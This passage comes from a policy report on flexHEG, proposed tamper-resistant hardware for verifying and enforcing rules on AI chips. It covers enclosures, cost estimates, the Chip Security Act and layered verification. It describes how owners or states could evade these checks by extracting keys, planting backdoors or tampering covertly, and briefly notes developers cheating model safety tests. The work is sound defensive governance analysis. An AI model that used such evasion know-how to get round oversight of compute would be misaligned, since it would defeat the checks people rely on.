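Someone also has to decide what the rules are. A device could hash each firmware update, count the valid signatures from different parties on a list of n, and install the update only if there were at least k. If seven of ten signatures were needed, a state would have to control four to block a change by itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the series, expect major states to insist on a veto. The party most tolerant of risk would then determine how strict the rules could be. A majority could extend the existing rules to prevent a single state from shutting everything down by withholding its signature.

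Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on a binding ruleset, even though a ruleset would make it harder for a state to abandon the agreement suddenly. With verification, if one side openly stopped complying, the other could respond at once. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way round the controls could remove the restrictions on its own chips and then veto any repair, while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

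### The original vision and its revision

FlexHEG began as a plan for enforcement. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, proposed that chips check their own compliance, with no need for chip registers, location tracking or human inspections. The idea came from David Dalrymple, who later co-wrote the first part of the 2025 series. It was appealing because governments could trust that the chips complied with the rules without learning who owned them or what they were being used for.

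In *flexHEG*, a talk he gave two months before the series came out, Dalrymple (2025) said the hardware must never become a tool for secret surveillance, whatever updates it receives. He also said it must work with no outgoing connection and block only what a published policy forbids. Policies could change as often as every ten minutes to deal with an emergency, but an update could also permanently rule out certain future policies. He cited a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, as proof that software without exploitable bugs is possible, but was less sure about defences against physical attack.

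Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged that early versions could not meet this standard. One obstacle is that a chip can't observe intent. When a model searches a program for security holes, its calculations may be the same whether the user wants to fix the holes or exploit them. Another is that nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a device to test for it automatically, especially when the developer may be trying to cheat the test. Some information therefore has to go to people who can judge it.

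The plan also required almost complete confidence in hardware that nobody had yet used on a large scale, so early devices would still need inspections and a register. To limit future rules permanently, engineers would have to define something like a "backdoor" in a formal language and put the definition into firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even if they managed it, the states in charge might not agree to restrict themselves.

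The 2025 series therefore treats automatic enforcement as one option among several. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the spirit of the original would be to use the devices for verification, and perhaps for owners' voluntary commitments, without forced updates.

### Objections to remote control

Chipmakers and the Chinese government have both objected to built-in controls, though neither was responding to flexHEG in particular. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia compares building one in to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it.

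China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over its H20 chip. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and reports of "remote shutdown" technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had any backdoor allowing remote access or control.

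The American chip industry also doubts that such controls would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the location tracking proposed in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, claims that Nvidia representatives told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Tracking a chip's location is much simpler than checking its workload.

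Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling compute could invite abuse. They would confine enforcement to specialised AI chips, require several states to approve every rule, and perhaps guarantee that small clusters could always run any workload. They also argue that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEG would make it more private and less one-sided. Baker and colleagues also recommend requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action.

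FlexHEG answers part of Nvidia's complaint, because its controls would be public and no single government would hold the key. But a guarantee that small clusters can always run would have to be in firmware that nobody can force owners to update, so any flaw in it might be permanent. Expiring licences would also give their issuer the power that China's regulator fears. Sharing that power among several states would reassure Beijing only if China were one of them and had a veto.

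A device that verifies without enforcing avoids the shutdown problem, because it cannot switch off the chip at someone else's request. Aarne and Petrie add that owners would always know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse. Refusing would be harder for a company whose own government requires the proof by law.

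## Protecting the checks from tampering and getting them deployed

A flexHEG device stays in its owner's data centre, so the owner has unlimited time to study it. An owner who extracts the signing key, or alters what the guarantee processor measures, can attach a valid signature to a false claim. How much protection the device needs depends on who the owner is and whether they mind being caught tampering.

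### Who might tamper

A company under domestic law is a covert adversary. Petrie and Aarne expect it to tell only a few trusted employees about the tampering, since any of them might report it. It would probably tamper with a few chips that it could claim to have lost, or exploit firmware flaws that it could pass off as accidents. They cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees helped alter cars so that the cars wrongly passed emissions tests.

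A state that secretly cheats on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering with the devices. It may also have helped design or build them, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness. But it risks being caught by random inspections or rival intelligence agencies. A state that breaks the treaty openly, an overt adversary, does not face this risk. It could assign thousands of experts and apply whatever they found to all its chips.

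Tamper-evident packaging, which shows whether someone has interfered with a chip, may be enough for verification, because a forbidden training run needs many altered chips and inspectors only have to find one. Suppose a state tampers with 1,000 of its 100,000 devices, and inspectors examine 500 at random but recognise tampering only half the time. They still have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) of detecting at least one altered device.

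Seals that reveal tampering aren't enough to enforce binding rules, because a state that has openly abandoned the rules doesn't care about broken seals. The packaging has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it disables the chip before the owner can remove the controls.

Neither kind has to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne want cheating not to be worthwhile for most actors, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that made violations less attractive through inspections. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member.

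### The secure enclosure

The simplest enclosure would use locks, seals and cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. Data centres already have cameras, and this approach needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, so designers would combine several kinds.

A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect interference as it happens. One design embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls, so breaking through them changes the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers or abnormal voltages and temperatures, and a battery keeps them running if the owner cuts the power.

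What happens next depends on what the enclosure is protecting. To keep secrets safe, it can erase the chip's data and keys, after which the device can no longer sign claims. To prevent future misuse, it has to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts. Engineers could add these to existing devices.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could make the chip inoperable. The chip's designer would have to include them from the start.
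- Nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat, could burn out the circuits. This is the most experimental option.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the trigger separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely.

A device could also derive its secret key from the physical properties of its enclosure. Opening the enclosure would change those properties and destroy the key, even without a battery. But generating the key may take seconds, while stopping some attacks requires a response within milliseconds. Also, losing the key would disable the chip only if the chip depended on something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. Even then, a single leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every device.

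Cooling makes tamper protection harder. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while a barrier around both has to let the heat out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, or sealing a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and transferring its heat at the wall.

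Repairs are the other difficulty, because every repair that involves opening an enclosure gives the owner an excuse to get inside it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Spare chips in a sealed rack would reduce the need for repairs. This approach suits Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where chips communicate through central switches, better than Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

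Large enclosures are quicker to design, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack, but each breach exposes more chips. To free 10,000 chips, an attacker would have to open 10,000 single-chip enclosures but only 139 racks of 72 chips each.

### How strong current protections are

The American security standard FIPS 140 gives its highest rating, level 4, to hardware with the strongest physical defences. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers broke an older IBM model. All four are small cryptographic processors, which produce far less heat than an AI chip.

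Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because a thief may need to breach only one device to steal a model's weights, while a state escaping a licensing scheme may need to breach thousands or millions. Shavit's scheme is less vulnerable because it relies on inspectors to look for tampering, not on the chip to resist it.

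Rival states also have to trust whoever designed the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie note that a deliberate weakness may be harder to find in a physical defence than in encryption, where there have been long-lasting suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two standards. They suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside another's, or having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips. The second arrangement gives the builder good reason to make the enclosures strong. It wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in the processor could let the builder restrict its rival's chips.

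Confidential computing is the closest thing to flexHEG already on the market. In April 2025, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin racks would extend the protection to all 72 GPUs in each rack and the links between them. Protecting more than a single server removes a major obstacle to verifying large training runs.

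These protections remain vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. They showed that it also undermines confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these features, but a prover has physical access by definition.

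Petrie and Aarne thought this kind of security might be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. TEE.fail weakens that argument, because an attack this cheap doesn't require a major effort. Regulators would have to rely more on inspections.

### Costs and development time

As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne think data-centre operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support. Encryption could use up much of this. They assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. For the NVLink connections that carry data between an H100 and its neighbours, this comes to

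(900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%, and traffic on the slower route to the wider network only about 0.5%. If these shares translate roughly into costs, encrypting network traffic would be affordable almost anywhere, NVLink would need regulation behind it, and memory would need strong political support. Dedicated encryption hardware might reduce all three. Building components twice, so that each bloc could trust its own, would add to the bill. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rise from 5% to 10%.

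Adding flexHEG to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started work in December 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted devices or new firmware could be in use within two to four years if they turned out to be easy to integrate.

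These figures measure how long old chips stay competitive, which matters less if the law sets a fixed limit on training compute. A few thousand H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year even if competitors had many faster chips, so a verifier would still need to register, retrofit or retire old chips.

Petrie and Aarne outline a $10–100 million research effort, divided into four projects:

| Project | Person-years |
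|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of each chip's operations | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of those records | 14 or more |

That makes roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work before anyone combines the parts. This work would cost little compared with a frontier data centre, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than access to the hardware. A third party can design a network card, but can only install it in a large data centre if the chip designer or operator cooperates.

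### Where deployment stands in December 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That target now looks unachievable. Even if a retrofit had begun when they published and gone smoothly, it would have taken until April 2027, and there is no public evidence that a complete device is close to mass production.

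Parts of the system already exist. The British agency ARIA funded the reports, and an early prototype monitors chips by measuring their power use at high resolution. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have worked on using confidential computing to produce signed records of how a model was trained. The 2026 experiments with workload classifiers are further progress, but a classifier running on ordinary hardware is not protected by a secure enclosure.

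Petrie and colleagues had hoped that American export controls and commercial demand for security would together bring the technology into use. They relied especially on the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. From 2026, it would have required strict security at certain foreign data centres running controlled models. Governments could then have extended those requirements to verification. But the Commerce Department never enforced the framework and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

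The nearest replacement is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The act was not yet law on 5 December, when lawmakers were still pressing for action (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026).

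The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the buyer's premises would qualify, so the mechanism need not be a feature of the chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

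Stronger mechanisms would come later, if at all. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so a requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. Another version of the bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, lists tamper prevention and workload verification, flexHEG's two main functions, among the subjects for study. Both are therefore still only possible topics for a government report.

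Location checks are closer to use. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

But location checks can't verify what a chip is used to train. A chip can be in the building named in its export licence and still be used for a forbidden training run, perhaps by a customer working remotely from another country. Location data would mainly help with the ownership register that Shavit's scheme requires. Rehman notes that the bill would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Even a complete record of exports would omit chips that stay in the United States.

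Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year. It would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, similar to flexHEG's expiring licences. The licence would control who can use a chip, but a regulator would still need separate evidence of what the chip was used to train.

### Evidence from outside the chip

A verifier that can't wait for new hardware could combine several weaker sources of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, based on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself.

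| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of the chip's activity | Untrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, including flexHEG | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings | Unsolved technical problems; analysis needs trusted clusters |
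| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Chips and sensors can help show that a known data centre is doing what its owner declared, but they cannot reveal a data centre that nobody has declared. Finding undeclared sites takes intelligence work, informants or satellite images.

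Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which would make the combination much stronger than any single layer. If each of the six had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all of them less than 2% of the time. In practice, some failures would coincide. A state that can intimidate whistleblowers can also coach the people whom inspectors interview, and an owner with unsupervised access to a server can interfere with both the chip and the sensors around it.

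The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, so an agreement reached soon would depend mostly on them. The Volkswagen case suggests they could fail, since the deception went ahead even though dozens of people took part in it. Sensors could be added next without new AI chips, but a verifier would still have to repeat part of the work to check the data or settings.

### The case against hardware mechanisms

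The industry groups that oppose the Chip Security Act say that location checks first need validation "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a technology at that scale without deploying it. It adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so software could add location to those reports. This is a reasonable answer for location checks, but a much weaker one for workload verification, where the central methods still need years of research.

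Another objection is that extra hardware creates extra ways to attack a chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state could plant a back door to sabotage a rival's chips, by shutting them down or introducing subtle errors, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian centrifuges. One of their remedies is to fit guarantee processors from different manufacturers, but this makes a device less reliable. If the device locks whenever two processors disagree, either manufacturer could halt it by making its own processor give the wrong answer. The draft Chip Security Act is more cautious and, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

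Critics can also object to the timing. Some doubt that AI will become so dangerous and see the hardware as an elaborate answer to a speculative problem, while others expect dangerous systems before the hardware is ready. Petrie and colleagues accept that one of these groups may be right, but reply that the research would be useful anyway, because stronger enclosures would protect model weights from theft and even a few trustworthy devices would let rival states test a model together. A few devices might also be enough to build the small trusted cluster that Shavit's proposal needs to repeat segments of a training run, without replacing the world's chips.
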